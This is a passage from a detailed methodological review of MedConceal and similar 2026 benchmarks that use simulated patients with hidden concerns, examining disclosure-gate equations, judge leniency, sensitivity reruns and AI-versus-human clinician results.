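After *n* such turns the evidence is *p*(1 − αⁿ), which approaches *p* but never reaches it. A clinician whose turns always earn less than 0.20 will therefore never open the concern, however long the conversation lasts. For the same reason, a small change in the threshold can have a large effect. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 delays a good interviewer by a turn, but it prevents a mediocre one whose turns earn between 0.20 and 0.25 from ever opening the concern.

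Evidence also fades over time. If a clinician asks one good question worth 0.5 and then talks about something that scores 0, the evidence reaches 0.175, then falls to 0.114 and 0.074, and the concern stays hidden. This fading is a reasonable model of a patient who was about to say something when the doctor changed the subject.

Han and colleagues do not say whether 0.20 is the high threshold or the lower one, a point the main example simplifies. If it is the lower one and *N* is 2, the concern in that example opens on turn three instead of turn two.

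### When a concern counts as addressed

In the intervention task, the clinician also has to deal with the primary concern after it opens. A second logistic model uses the same ten scores to produce *q*(*t*), which measures how well the turn addresses the concern. The simulator averages it over time in the same way:

*A*(*t*+1) = β*A*(*t*) + (1 − β)*q*(*t*).

*A* is the addressing evidence and β is its smoothing constant. Reaching a threshold is not enough this time. A turn counts as a hit only if

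*q*(*t*) ≥ η and *A*(*t*+1) ≥ *T*ₐ.

The first condition requires the current turn to be good, whatever the clinician did before. The second requires enough evidence overall. A hit on turn *t* is eligible only if *t* − τ ≥ *L*, where τ is the turn on which the concern opened and *L* is the minimum lag. The concern becomes addressed after *K* eligible hits in a row. The clinician succeeds at the case if the primary concern is addressed at any point.

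The published settings are β = 0.70 and *T*ₐ = 0.30. Suppose the addressing evidence starts at zero when the concern opens, and each later turn scores *q* = 0.5. The evidence is then 0.150, 0.255 and 0.329 after the first three turns, so the first possible hit comes on the third turn.

The average gap between opening a concern and addressing it was exactly 3.0 turns for several AI systems and 3.3 for the human clinicians, which suggests that the rules impose a three-turn minimum. If so, a clinician with eight turns has to open the concern by the fifth to address it in time.

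Requiring several turns makes sense for a fear or a false belief, since people rarely change their minds after one reassuring remark. It makes less sense for practical obstacles. Once James had explained that he could not afford his inhaler, his doctor could solve the problem in one sentence by prescribing a cheaper generic, but MedConceal would apparently still require two more turns on the subject.

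Liu and colleagues criticize earlier gates, including MedConceal's, for being described in too little detail to rebuild. The MedConceal paper does omit the fitted weights and the values of *N*, *L*, *K* and η, but Han and colleagues provide code and configuration files separately.

### Gates that respond to questions or skill

The simplest alternative is to have the patient answer only what the clinician asks. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct psychiatric interviews, the simulator first identifies which item in the patient's hidden profile a question is about. If it finds one, the patient can talk about that item. Otherwise, the patient reveals nothing from the profile and either expresses uncertainty or says there is no such problem.

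This rule stops the simulated patient from oversharing but, like the similar rule in MAQuE, it mainly tests the ability to extract information. It may also penalize good interviewing, because an open question such as "What's been worrying you most?" isn't aimed at any particular item and might reveal nothing. MedConceal, by contrast, has two features that reward such questions.

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes the Adaptive Virtual Patient, which opens up as the therapist shows skill. On each turn, LLMs give the therapist 0 to 2 points for each of three kinds of empathy (interpreting what the patient means, reacting with emotion and reflecting it back) and 0 to 2 for exploration, such as an open question. Leaving out a small random term, the running score is

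*D* = 0.2 × the sum over all turns of (0.15 + empathy points + 3 × exploration points).

When the score is below 4.5, the patient gives only superficial answers. From 4.5 she shares personal details, and from 10 she can talk about the most sensitive material. The LLM that writes her replies does not receive that material until the score is high enough, so it cannot reveal it early. Reaching the middle level takes six to eight skilled turns or about 150 neutral ones.

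These weights approximate the relative effects of empathy and exploration in a statistical model of nearly 2,000 hours of psychotherapy transcripts. Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 sessions, half with the adaptive patient and half with an ordinary prompted version. The adaptive patient opened up as the therapist explored, while the ordinary version showed no steady change. But the ordinary version's prompt included every sensitive topic and did not tell it to withhold any, so this comparison does not test whether such an instruction would have worked.

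In this system, points don't decrease over time, and a harsh remark doesn't reduce them. A therapist could earn the patient's confidence, insult her and continue from the same score.

### Gates that depend on trust

PATIENTACT tracks each simulated client's trust on a scale from 1.0 to 4.0. Trust starts at 2.5 and can fall. Each item in the client's memory has its own trust threshold, low for something like trouble getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. The client can disclose an item only if the therapist has touched on its subject and trust is high enough. If the subject comes up too early, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

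After each exchange, trust moves by 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction. A therapist needs four slight gains to raise trust from 2.5 to the 3.5 required for some items, and one serious mistake cancels two of those gains. Anxious clients lose trust quickly when they sense rejection, and avoidant clients gain it slowly. The design draws on a study of 212 real counseling sessions, which found that losses of trust were larger than gains but less frequent.

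Sabour and colleagues tested the gate by removing parts of it. People with a background in psychology rated how naturally clients paced their disclosures, on a scale from 1 to 5. The full system scored 4.15. The score fell to 3.22 when every item was available regardless of trust, and to 3.40 when the whole profile was in the prompt. Ratings of how authentic the client's resistance seemed fell slightly more with the whole profile in the prompt (by 1.04) than with every item available (by 0.94). So it helps both to make disclosure depend on trust and to keep locked material away from the LLM that writes the replies.

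An LLM judge using the same guidelines gave all three versions similar pacing scores, with 4.42 for the full system, 4.33 without the trust rule and 4.38 with the whole profile in the prompt. A developer who relied on that judge could have released a system with a broken gate.

In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), the simulated patient can reveal a hidden fact only when trust has reached a threshold and a condition specific to that fact has been met. Trust rises when the psychiatrist is considerate, stays the same when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive, so neither kindness nor a well-aimed question is enough on its own. As in the Adaptive Virtual Patient, the LLM that writes the replies never receives facts that are still locked. The design is promising, but the system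 is still in development and Mohta and colleagues report no results, so the paper does not yet show that combining the two requirements works.

### A gate that closes again

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI companions with a gate that can close after a misstep. In one example, a woman is terrified about getting married next year. Her deepest fear is losing control of her life, and she least wants to hear that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. When the companion recognizes that marriage feels to her like giving up her say in her own life, she talks about losing control. The warmest-sounding reply, which calls her fear normal and tells her that the couple will be so happy together, dismisses what she is afraid of. She answers "mm." and the gate closes.

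The gate has five levels, from 0 to 4. The user gives surface facts at levels 0 and 1, shares feelings at levels 2 and 3, and reveals the most vulnerable material at level 4. A reply that makes the user feel accurately heard raises the level to 2, and the companion must then reach level 3 before level 4. Judging the user, or doing what the user dreads, lowers the level by one. If the companion lectures the user at level 3, the level drops to 2, and the companion needs two more successes to reach level 4.

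The user also becomes guarded about the subject, for example by joking about it or saying that it isn't that bad. Before revealing something painful, the user usually says half a sentence about it to see how the other person reacts. This behavior is the most like James's remark about losing his job, because the clinician has to notice a hint and follow it up.

The rule for bland replies is hard to defend, because it drops any level above 1 straight to 1. At level 4, a polite but empty answer lowers the level by three, while an insulting one lowers it by only one. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that a companion could not keep a user's deepest trust with perfunctory replies, and they acknowledge that the theories behind the gate do not cover it.

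This gate is also very strict. On average, no companion came close to the deepest level in 20 turns, and only about 2% of the companions' turns earned deep trust. In MedConceal, two good turns can be enough. The right amount of reluctance probably depends on the patient and the secret. Someone may tell a doctor at once about a problem they would take months to mention to a friend.

| Gate | What opens a concern | What a misstep costs | A human behavior it omits |
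|---|---|---|---|
| *DIPSY* | A question aimed at that item | Nothing | Reluctance to answer |
| Adaptive Virtual Patient | A running total of empathy and exploration | Nothing already earned | Withdrawing after a hurtful remark |
| MedConceal | Recent turns that score well | Fading evidence, but only while the concern is hidden | Withdrawing after a disclosure goes badly |
| PATIENTACT | The right subject and enough trust | Trust, sometimes with open resistance | Arriving with unusually high or low trust |
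| Mohta and colleagues | A specific condition and enough trust | Trust | Revealing part of a fact |
| CompanionBench | Earning each level in order | One or more levels | Telling a machine what one would not tell a person |

The most important behavior MedConceal omits is probably a patient's withdrawal after a clinician responds badly. Suppose a woman admits that she put off a test because she was ashamed, and the clinician scolds her. A real patient might say nothing more. In MedConceal the concern stays revealed, and the clinician can still address it in later turns. The scolding would presumably get a low score for that turn but carry no lasting penalty.

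MedConceal also doesn't set a separate threshold for each concern. Its family offsets can make one kind of concern harder to draw out than another, but two fears in the same case differ only in how well the clinician's words match them. A mild worry about side effects and a terror of dying would need the same amount of evidence.

### Where MedConceal's weights come from

The equations combine the scores using weights that must be set separately. Han and colleagues fitted these weights to pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model instead of a person. They then replayed dialogues with various thresholds before choosing the final settings.

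The weights therefore come from a model's estimate of when a patient would open up, not from data on real patients who did or did not disclose something. Communication research explains why the ten features are on the list, but it does not establish how many points of empathy make up for a badly aimed question. How closely the resulting behavior matches that of real patients is a separate question, but even a perfectly consistent gate could give the features the wrong relative weights.

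### Does the recorded state match the conversation?

Han and colleagues had an independent annotator check 160 single turns from the human clinicians' dialogues without seeing the evaluator's decisions. The annotator judged whether the patient had revealed a concern in 80 turns and whether the clinician had addressed it in the other 80. The evaluator had marked 40 turns in each group as "yes" and 40 as "no".

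The annotator agreed with the evaluator on 140 of the 160 turns (87.5%). Because the sample was balanced, chance agreement was 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.75 (0.725 for reveals and 0.775 for addressing). This is much higher than the kappa of 0.374 for the severity labels. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.427 for the turn labels that control their gate, although sorting replies into eight classes is harder than answering yes or no.

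The annotator also read 24 whole dialogues and marked the turn on which the patient revealed the first concern. This turn matched the simulator's record exactly in 20 dialogues and was within one turn of it in 22, with an average difference of 0.29 turns. In 11 of the 12 intervention dialogues, the annotator's marks and the simulator's record both included a turn at which the concern became addressed, and the turn was the same in 10 of those 11. In the twelfth, only one of the two included such a turn.

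This is good evidence that the record roughly follows what a reader would see in the human clinicians' conversations. But there was only one annotator, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. The 160 turns also all came from human clinicians, who wrote about 24 words per turn in the confirmation task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 68. If the evaluator is too generous or too strict with long, polished replies, this check would not show it, and the error would bias the comparison between humans and AI systems.

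### Changing the settings

A good benchmark should give similar results under slightly different design choices. Han and colleagues tested this with two AI systems, Doctor-R1 and Qwen-3.5-9B. They changed one setting at a time and reran all 300 dialogues, because when a patient opens up affects what the patient says next. They also replaced the turn evaluator with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

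The confirmation score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and is for naming the right categories of concern. The intervention figure is the share of cases in which the system addressed the primary concern.

| Setting | Confirmation: Doctor-R1 | Confirmation: Qwen | Intervention: Doctor-R1 | Intervention: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | 0.670 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Reveal threshold 0.25 instead of 0.20 | 0.638 | 0.536 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
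| α = 0.55 instead of 0.65 | 0.634 | 0.572 | – | – |
| Addressing threshold 0.25 instead of 0.30 | – | – | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| β = 0.60 instead of 0.70 | – | – | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| No offsets for families of concerns | 0.616 | 0.570 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as turn evaluator | 0.619 | 0.560 | 0.103 | 0.077 |

Doctor-R1 stayed ahead of Qwen in every row except the one without the family offsets, where Qwen succeeded in five intervention cases and Doctor-R1 in four, which is effectively a tie. The ranking of these two systems mostly held, but that is little evidence of whether the order of all five systems would hold, or the order of AI systems and humans.

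The ranking also depends on the measure. Under the published settings, Qwen drew out more concerns than Doctor-R1 (reveal rates of 0.431 and 0.348, respectively) but was much worse at naming the concerns' categories afterwards. Qwen still drew out more concerns at the higher threshold, where the reveal rates fell to 0.250 for Qwen and 0.156 for Doctor-R1.

The absolute scores changed a great deal. Doctor-R1's intervention success fell from 0.150 (45 successes) to 0.023 (seven) when the reveal threshold rose by 0.05, and to 0.013 (four) without the family offsets. Most of Doctor-R1's successes therefore depended on the offsets, which came from the pseudo-labels and had no direct basis in patient behavior.

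Some scores moved in a surprising direction. Lowering the addressing threshold should make success easier, but Doctor-R1's success rate halved. Qwen's confirmation score more than doubled when the reveal threshold was raised, even though this makes patients more guarded. Qwen scored between 0.536 and 0.572 after every change, including the change of evaluator, but only 0.225 under the published settings, so its large deficit in the main results may be peculiar to that one run.

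Han and colleagues point out that intervention success requires two transitions and that each can change what the patient says next. That explains why the scores are unstable, but not why a more lenient rule should lower them. Rerunning the published settings unchanged would show how much of the variation is random, but the reported tests do not include this. Liu and colleagues reran their simulator unchanged, and no system moved by more than one place out of 12. When they used a prompted GPT-5.1 as the simulator instead, no system moved by more than two places, but every score rose by about half a point, so scores from the two simulators are not comparable even though the rankings are similar.

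The researchers could not ask 159 people to repeat their conversations under each setting, so there are no such reruns for the human clinicians' intervention success rate of 0.427. Instead, the researchers recalculated reveal rates from the existing transcripts at a range of thresholds. Every system's rate fell as the patient became more guarded, and the human clinicians' rate fell least. This suggests that a stricter gate would not remove the clinicians' lead in drawing out concerns. However, the recalculation used the patient's original replies, and a more guarded patient would have replied differently.

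## Measuring whether a clinician draws the concern out

MedConceal's confirmation task produces two records of each conversation. The simulator's state marks each hidden concern as revealed or still hidden, and the clinician afterwards submits a list of findings, each with a category and a short description. The two records can differ, because a clinician may hear about a concern and leave it off the list, or list a concern that the patient never disclosed. Han and colleagues therefore score them separately.

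### Scoring an invented case

Suppose a 61-year-old bus driver with an irregular heartbeat is reluctant to start a blood thinner. He has three hidden concerns. He is afraid of bleeding to death, as his father did. He believes he needs the drug only on days when he can feel his heart flutter. And he worries about losing wages whenever he goes for a blood test, a concern in MedConceal's financial category.

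The reveal rate is the share of hidden concerns that the simulator records as disclosed. It does not depend on what the clinician writes down.

For the findings, an LLM judge looks for matches with the hidden concerns, using each finding and each concern only once. Then

precision = matches / findings submitted,

recall = matches / hidden concerns,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

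F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The coarse versions of these scores require only the right category, while the fine versions require the specific concern, supported by something the patient said.

The matched-but-no-reveal rate (MBNR) is the share of cases in which a finding matches a hidden concern but the simulator recorded no disclosure. It is meant to distinguish real elicitation from good guesses.

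Three invented doctors interview the driver. Adams draws out the fear and the lost wages, then submits "afraid of a fatal bleed" and "cannot afford the tablets". The second finding is in the right category but is the wrong problem. Brown asks only about symptoms and draws out no concerns, but guesses "afraid of a fatal bleed", which a lenient judge accepts. Clark draws out all three concerns but submits only "confused by medical terms", which is a communication barrier.

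| Doctor | Reveal rate | Coarse precision, recall, F1 | Fine precision, recall, F1 | Counts toward MBNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.40 | No |
| Brown | 0/3 = 0 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.50 | Yes |
| Clark | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No |

Brown gets a higher fine F1 than Adams without drawing anything out, and Clark gets a perfect reveal rate but zero on every other measure. If these three interviews were the whole test, the MBNR would be 1/3.

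A low MBNR isn't always a good sign, because a clinician who submits hardly any findings will have few matches of any kind, including unsupported ones.

### One conversation, two readers

The findings also depend on who writes them, even when the conversation is the same. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for diagnosis. Eight AI systems questioned simulated patients in 170 Chinese cases, 100 based on hospital records and 70 on online consultations. The study compared each system's diagnosis with the one DeepSeek-V3 made from the same conversation.

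Changing the reader that interprets the history shifted the F1 score for diagnosis by 2.2 to 19.0 points out of 100. It also reversed the order of 5 of the 28 pairs of systems on the hospital cases and 10 of the 28 on the online cases. A ranking of AI doctors by their final diagnoses therefore partly reflects how well they interpret a history, so a system that takes a good history can rank below one that takes a worse history but interprets it better.

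Zhang and colleagues also scored how well each system covered the questions that medical annotators considered most important. Across individual cases, this coverage correlated only weakly with diagnosis scores (0.15 on the hospital records and 0.10 on the online consultations), so neither score is a good substitute for the other.

Similarly, Han and colleagues scored the findings their human clinicians submitted and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its own findings from the same conversations. The human clinicians therefore have two rows in the results, with the same reveal rate but different scores for the findings.

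### The confirmation results

Each AI system took the test in two settings. In one, it had exactly eight turns, close to the human average of 8.2. In the longer setting, it could stop at any point after turn five, up to a limit of 20 turns, and the systems' averages ranged from 11.7 to 19.4 turns.

The last column of the table shows the number of findings submitted per hidden concern, calculated by dividing the published recall by the published precision. This calculation assumes that the scores pool all the cases together. The coarse and fine scores give the same result in every row, which suggests that the scores are pooled.

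| System | Turns | Reveal rate | Coarse F1 | Fine precision | Fine recall | Fine F1 | MBNR | Findings per 100 concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, own findings | about 8 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.523 | 0.227 | 57 |
| Humans, Claude's findings | about 8 | 0.558 | 0.652 | 0.504 | 0.646 | 0.567 | 0.257 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 0.522 | 0.619 | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.270 | 104 |
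| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | longer | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.470 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0.247 | 0.554 | 0.592 | 0.411 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | longer | 0.252 | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.440 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 72 |
| Doctor-R1 | 8 | 0.348 | 0.670 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.489 | 0.397 | 84 |
| Doctor-R1 | longer | 0.762 | 0.385 | 0.616 | 0.205 | 0.308 | 0.087 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 8 | 0.431 | 0.225 | 0.740 | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.057 | 15 |
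| Qwen-3.5-9B | longer | 0.934 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 63 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 8 | 0.520 | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.081 | 0.143 | 0.003 | 13 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | longer | 0.944 | 0.688 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.480 | 0.013 | 96 |

The human clinicians wrote 57 findings for every 100 hidden concerns. Of those findings, 72% matched a hidden concern, so they covered 41% of the concerns. Claude wrote more than twice as many findings from the same conversations. Only half of Claude's findings matched, but they covered 65% of the concerns. The clinicians had to type their findings into a form, which probably discouraged them from adding anything they were unsure about.

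Which list is better depends on its use. A nurse who has time to check each item with the patient might prefer Claude's list, while a doctor about to act on the list without another conversation would want the shorter and more accurate one. F1 doesn't account for this because it weights precision and recall equally.

At eight turns, the human clinicians had the highest reveal rate, but they led Claude by only 0.036. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07 around the difference in a similar comparison from the intervention task. If the uncertainty here is comparable, chance could easily account for the clinicians' lead.

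The two sets of findings that Claude wrote provide a better comparison, because they had the same reader and the same judge and do not depend on the disclosure gate. Claude's findings matched 64.6% of the concerns when it read the human clinicians' conversations and 51.3% when it read its own, with almost the same precision. This suggests that patients told the human clinicians more, although some of the human conversations ran past eight turns.

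An LLM judge also rated how the clinicians talked, but these ratings poorly predicted who drew out concerns. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude scored 1.90 for empathy, GPT-5.2 scored 1.88, and the human clinicians scored 1.26, yet GPT-5.2 had the lowest reveal rate.

### Types of concern and types of clinician

At eight turns, the human clinicians had a higher reveal rate than the best AI system on three of the four types of concern. Han and colleagues chose the best AI system separately for each type, which made the comparison harder for the humans. In the longer setting, the best systems revealed 92% to 96% of the concerns of each type, usually after 19 or 20 turns.

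The narrow range is unsurprising, because the gate treats different kinds of concern almost alike.

The severity of a case's primary concern also made little difference. Human clinicians drew out 60% of the concerns when severity was high and 54% when it was moderate.

The clinician's first language made a larger difference. Clinicians whose first language was English had a reveal rate of 0.688, compared with 0.504 for the others, although everyone in the study was fluent. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). But the two groups' findings were almost equally good, with fine F1 scores of 0.528 and 0.522.

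The native speakers may have heard more concerns but not written them down. Alternatively, the gate may have given them credit for idiomatic phrasing when the patients had not said more. Having one reader write findings for both groups' conversations would help show which explanation is right. If the second is, the human average in MedConceal understates how well the non-native speakers drew out concerns.

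### Matches without a recorded disclosure

GPT-5.2's results are hard to reconcile with the judge's instructions to give no credit for guesses. In 54% of its cases, a finding matched a hidden concern although the simulator had recorded no disclosure. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 relied more on inference after the conversation than on what patients disclosed. But if the judge had followed its instructions, the MBNR would be close to zero.

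The reveal rate shows the same conflict. GPT-5.2's findings matched 41.1% of the hidden concerns, but the simulator recorded only 24.7% as revealed. Even if GPT-5.2 reported every revealed concern correctly, about two-fifths of its matches must have been for concerns the simulator had not recorded as revealed.

The judge may have accepted plausible guesses. If so, GPT-5.2's scores for findings are too high, and the other systems' scores may be too.

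The patients may also have talked about their concerns before the gate opened. The gate would not detect this, because it barely uses the patient's replies. A patient's profile includes family and work details that can reveal a concern. For example, the bus driver might mention that he has already lost two shifts this month, which would give a careful reader grounds to list lost wages as a concern.

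Another measure in the benchmark gives this explanation some support. An LLM judge counted how many of five kinds of values patients expressed, such as wanting to stay in control or to avoid burdening their family. GPT-5.2's patients expressed 2.54 kinds on average, compared with 2.66 for the human clinicians' patients and 2.35 for Claude's, so they were evidently not unusually guarded. But values are not the same as hidden concerns, and this judge may have been lenient too.

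If the patients did speak up, the turn evaluator probably underrated GPT-5.2's questions. The blind check of single turns could not have detected this because it covered only human clinicians.

So at least one of GPT-5.2's low reveal rate and its respectable F1 must be misleading. The human clinicians' results have a milder form of the same problem, with an MBNR of 0.227. Correct guesses are an unlikely explanation for more than a fifth of cases, because the judge was instructed to reject guesses. Someone could check this by reading a sample of these conversations and marking whether the patient ever stated the concern.

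Human actors avoid some of this difficulty. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 32 psychiatrists played patients in text conversations with two versions of an AI interviewer. Each psychiatrist decided during the conversation whether the AI's questions justified disclosing a guarded fact. The same person judged the question and wrote the reply, which prevented the mismatch between decision and reply that can occur in MedConceal. This approach costs far more than software, and two psychiatrists may disagree about whether a question was good enough.

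### Many reveals but few correct findings

Qwen-3.5-9B has the opposite problem. In the longer setting, the simulator recorded 93.4% of the concerns as revealed, but Qwen's findings matched only 6.4%. Qwen submitted about 63 findings for every 100 concerns, but only one in ten matched. OpenBioLLM had almost the same reveal rate, and its findings matched 47.1% of the concerns.

Qwen may have summarized long conversations badly. Or it may have written turns that satisfied the gate without getting the patients to say anything specific, in which case the judge was right to reject its findings. Claude read the human clinicians' conversations, and having it read Qwen's as well would help show which happened.

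Qwen's reveal rate rose from 0.431 in the eight-turn setting to 0.934 in the longer one, but the extra turns probably don't explain all of the increase. Qwen's average words per turn also rose, from 25 to 73, while the other four systems' averages changed by less than three words, so something besides the length of the conversation must have differed between Qwen's two runs.

Qwen's eight-turn results look faulty too. It submitted only about 15 findings for every 100 concerns, and most were correct. Its coarse F1 was far higher in all the reruns with altered settings, so the original run may have failed when Qwen wrote up its findings. OpenBioLLM submitted even fewer findings at eight turns, and its low scores may have a similar cause.

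In the longer setting, Doctor-R1 drew out more concerns, with its reveal rate rising from 0.348 to 0.762, but it reported fewer findings, down from 84 to 33 per 100 concerns. Its fine F1 fell from 0.489 to 0.308, so a developer looking only at that score would wrongly conclude that the longer conversations had gone worse.

The paper's text gives OpenBioLLM a coarse F1 of 0.688 in the eight-turn setting, but the results table lists that score under the longer setting and gives 0.201 for eight turns. The table is almost certainly right, because each row's F1 matches the value calculated from its precision and recall. The best coarse F1 for an AI system at eight turns is therefore Doctor-R1's 0.670.

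### Which conclusions survive

The evidence still supports a modest human advantage over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in drawing out concerns at about eight turns. The reveal rates alone would not establish this advantage, but the comparison of Claude's two sets of findings also suggests it. The evidence also still shows that clinicians report much less than a reader can recover from their conversations, because that finding compares two lists from the same conversations. Some of Claude's extra matches may be guesses that the judge accepted, since Claude's findings matched 64.6% of the concerns when the simulator had recorded only 55.8% as revealed.

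The results do not support ranking the five AI systems by their findings, because two of the systems wrote almost nothing at eight turns, and one of those did much better in every rerun. They also do not show that GPT-5.2 is poor at eliciting concerns, since its patients may have disclosed more than the simulator recorded.

Qwen and OpenBioLLM had high reveal rates in long conversations, so they could eventually open nearly every gate. It is less certain whether patients had by then described their concerns clearly enough for a clinician to use, especially in Qwen's conversations.

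### Newer models and standard questions

All five systems are now old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several newer generations. There appear to be no published MedConceal results for the newer models, so the evidence about them comes from tests of related skills.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote the 333 cases. The model questions a simulated patient, uses tools to look up records and order tests, and records a diagnosis. It normally has up to 32 steps, including at most ten turns with the patient.

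To pass case *i*, the system must meet four requirements at once:

*s*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ × [*H*ᵢ = 1].

*D*ᵢ is 1 if the diagnosis is correct, *W*ᵢ is 1 if the system used every required tool, and *A*ᵢ is 1 if it followed the rules for using them. Each case has a list of "must-ask" topics, usually about four. *H*ᵢ is the share of these topics the system raised, and the bracket equals 1 only if it raised them all.

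Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 29.4% of cases. It made the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and covered an average of 89.9% of the must-ask topics, but it used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases. These figures roughly account for the low pass rate. If the model covers each of four topics with a probability of 0.90, it covers all four in about 65% of cases, and 0.907 × 0.441 × 0.65 is about 0.26. The model fails mainly because it doesn't use all the required tools, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how well it questions patients.

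The must-ask score is more relevant, but it measures whether the system asks direct questions more than whether it draws the concern out. An LLM judge gives credit when the system asks about a listed topic, whatever the patient answers, but not when the patient volunteers the information. A doctor who followed up James's remark about losing his job would earn credit only if money or work was on the list, and one who drew out the same problem by sympathizing and waiting would earn none.

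Newer models are not always better on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in MedConceal, covered 76.7% of the topics, well below Claude Opus 5. But the older GPT-4.1 covered 89.1%, compared with 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models were evidently already good at asking the expected questions several generations ago, so these scores can't show whether they have improved at drawing out concerns that are not on a list.

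DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results again show that asking questions and using the answers are different skills. The model covered 87.8% of the must-ask topics but diagnosed only 29.4% of cases correctly. When Fang and colleagues gave it the full intake information in a single message, it diagnosed 63.9% correctly.

They also measured how much the choice of judge matters by having different LLMs judge the must-ask topics in the same conversations, on a set of 50 cases. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate ranged from 20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge to 32% with GPT-5.4. When they reran the original judge unchanged, no model's pass rate changed by more than four points. Some judges are therefore substantially more lenient than others, so a lenient judge could realistically explain part of MedConceal's MBNR.

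### Filling in a form after a psychiatric interview

*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small study, compared how much AI and human interviewers could report after an interview. Six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one of two simulated patients for 20 minutes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, conducted ten interviews with the same two patients and sent about as many messages as the clinicians. Afterwards, the interviewers filled in a form covering ten facts, such as whether the patient had children, a job, previous treatment or a family history of mental illness.

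The clinicians' interviews left 50% of the fields unclear, compared with 22% for GPT-4o's. The clinicians' interviews established 7 of 18 facts that were true of the patient, and GPT-4o's established 22 of 25.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the clinicians more often declined to commit to an answer without clear evidence. That may partly explain the gap, but GPT-4o filled in the form from both sets of transcripts for this comparison, so the gap probably reflects mainly what the interviewers asked. The clinicians seem to have explored fewer subjects in more depth, which doesn't earn a higher score on a ten-item form.

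In its ten interviews, GPT-4o gave 21 definite answers on subjects that nobody had raised, compared with five in the clinicians' six interviews. All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct because "no" was the usual answer to those questions. A correct form is therefore weak evidence that the interviewer asked, just as a match in MedConceal is weak evidence that the patient disclosed the concern.

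The simulated patients also had something closer to a hidden concern, since they mentioned thoughts of self-harm only when the interviewer asked directly and with care. GPT-4o identified this concern in nine of ten interviews, and the clinicians did so in three of six. But GPT-4o obtained useful detail in only three of its nine, while the clinicians obtained it in two of their three.

In six interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after the disclosure without acknowledging it. One patient said they got tired of everything sometimes but weren't going to do anything, and GPT-4o next asked about concentration. When another patient with the same profile gave a similar answer, a clinician continued on the subject for six turns, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and finally access to means.

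The transcripts show that a clinician can draw a patient out with a remark, which a count of questions would miss. One clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more in response than they had to the previous question. About 9% of the clinicians' messages contained no question, whereas every message from GPT-4o contained one. The percentages are very uncertain because there were so few interviews, and GPT-4o is much older than the best current models.

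## Measuring whether a clinician resolves the concern

A patient can admit to a fear and still have it. MedConceal's intervention task tests how well the clinician then addresses the patient's primary concern and guides the patient toward the target plan.

Han and colleagues count a case as a success if the primary concern reaches the addressed state at any point in the conversation. They take this outcome from the simulator's record, which depends on the turn evaluator's scores and the addressing equations, rather than having a judge read the transcript afterwards and rate the clinician.

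### What success does not include

A success does not mean that the patient accepted the plan. Sessions with human clinicians ended when the patient accepted or after ten minutes, so the platform tracked acceptance, but Han and colleagues do not report it as a result. The AI conversations could last up to 20 turns but stopped as soon as the simulator marked the concern as addressed, so the patient made no decision after that point.

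The difference matters because patients can refuse treatment after a clinician has addressed their concern, or accept it when nobody has. The bus driver who fears bleeding to death might feel that the doctor took his fear seriously, understand the risk and still refuse the blood thinner. The mother in Barry's study accepted antibiotics although nobody had dealt with her wish to avoid them.

Simulated patients take no medication and have no real illness, so tests that use them can't directly measure adherence or health. Even with real patients, a consultation that feels successful may not lead to better health. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* followed people who had seen a general practitioner about low back pain. Those who found the doctor reassuring were more satisfied. General reassurance was also associated with feeling more able to cope and with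 slightly less pain three months later, but not with less disability.

### The results

The turn of success in the table is averaged over successful cases only. The fifth column is success divided by the reveal rate, which in this task is the share of cases in which the patient revealed the primary concern.

| System | Turns allowed | Success | Reveal rate | Success ÷ reveal rate | Turn of success | Turns from reveal to success |
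|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 8 on average | 0.427 | 0.487 | 0.88 | 7.1 | 3.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 0.293 | 0.313 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 3.08 |
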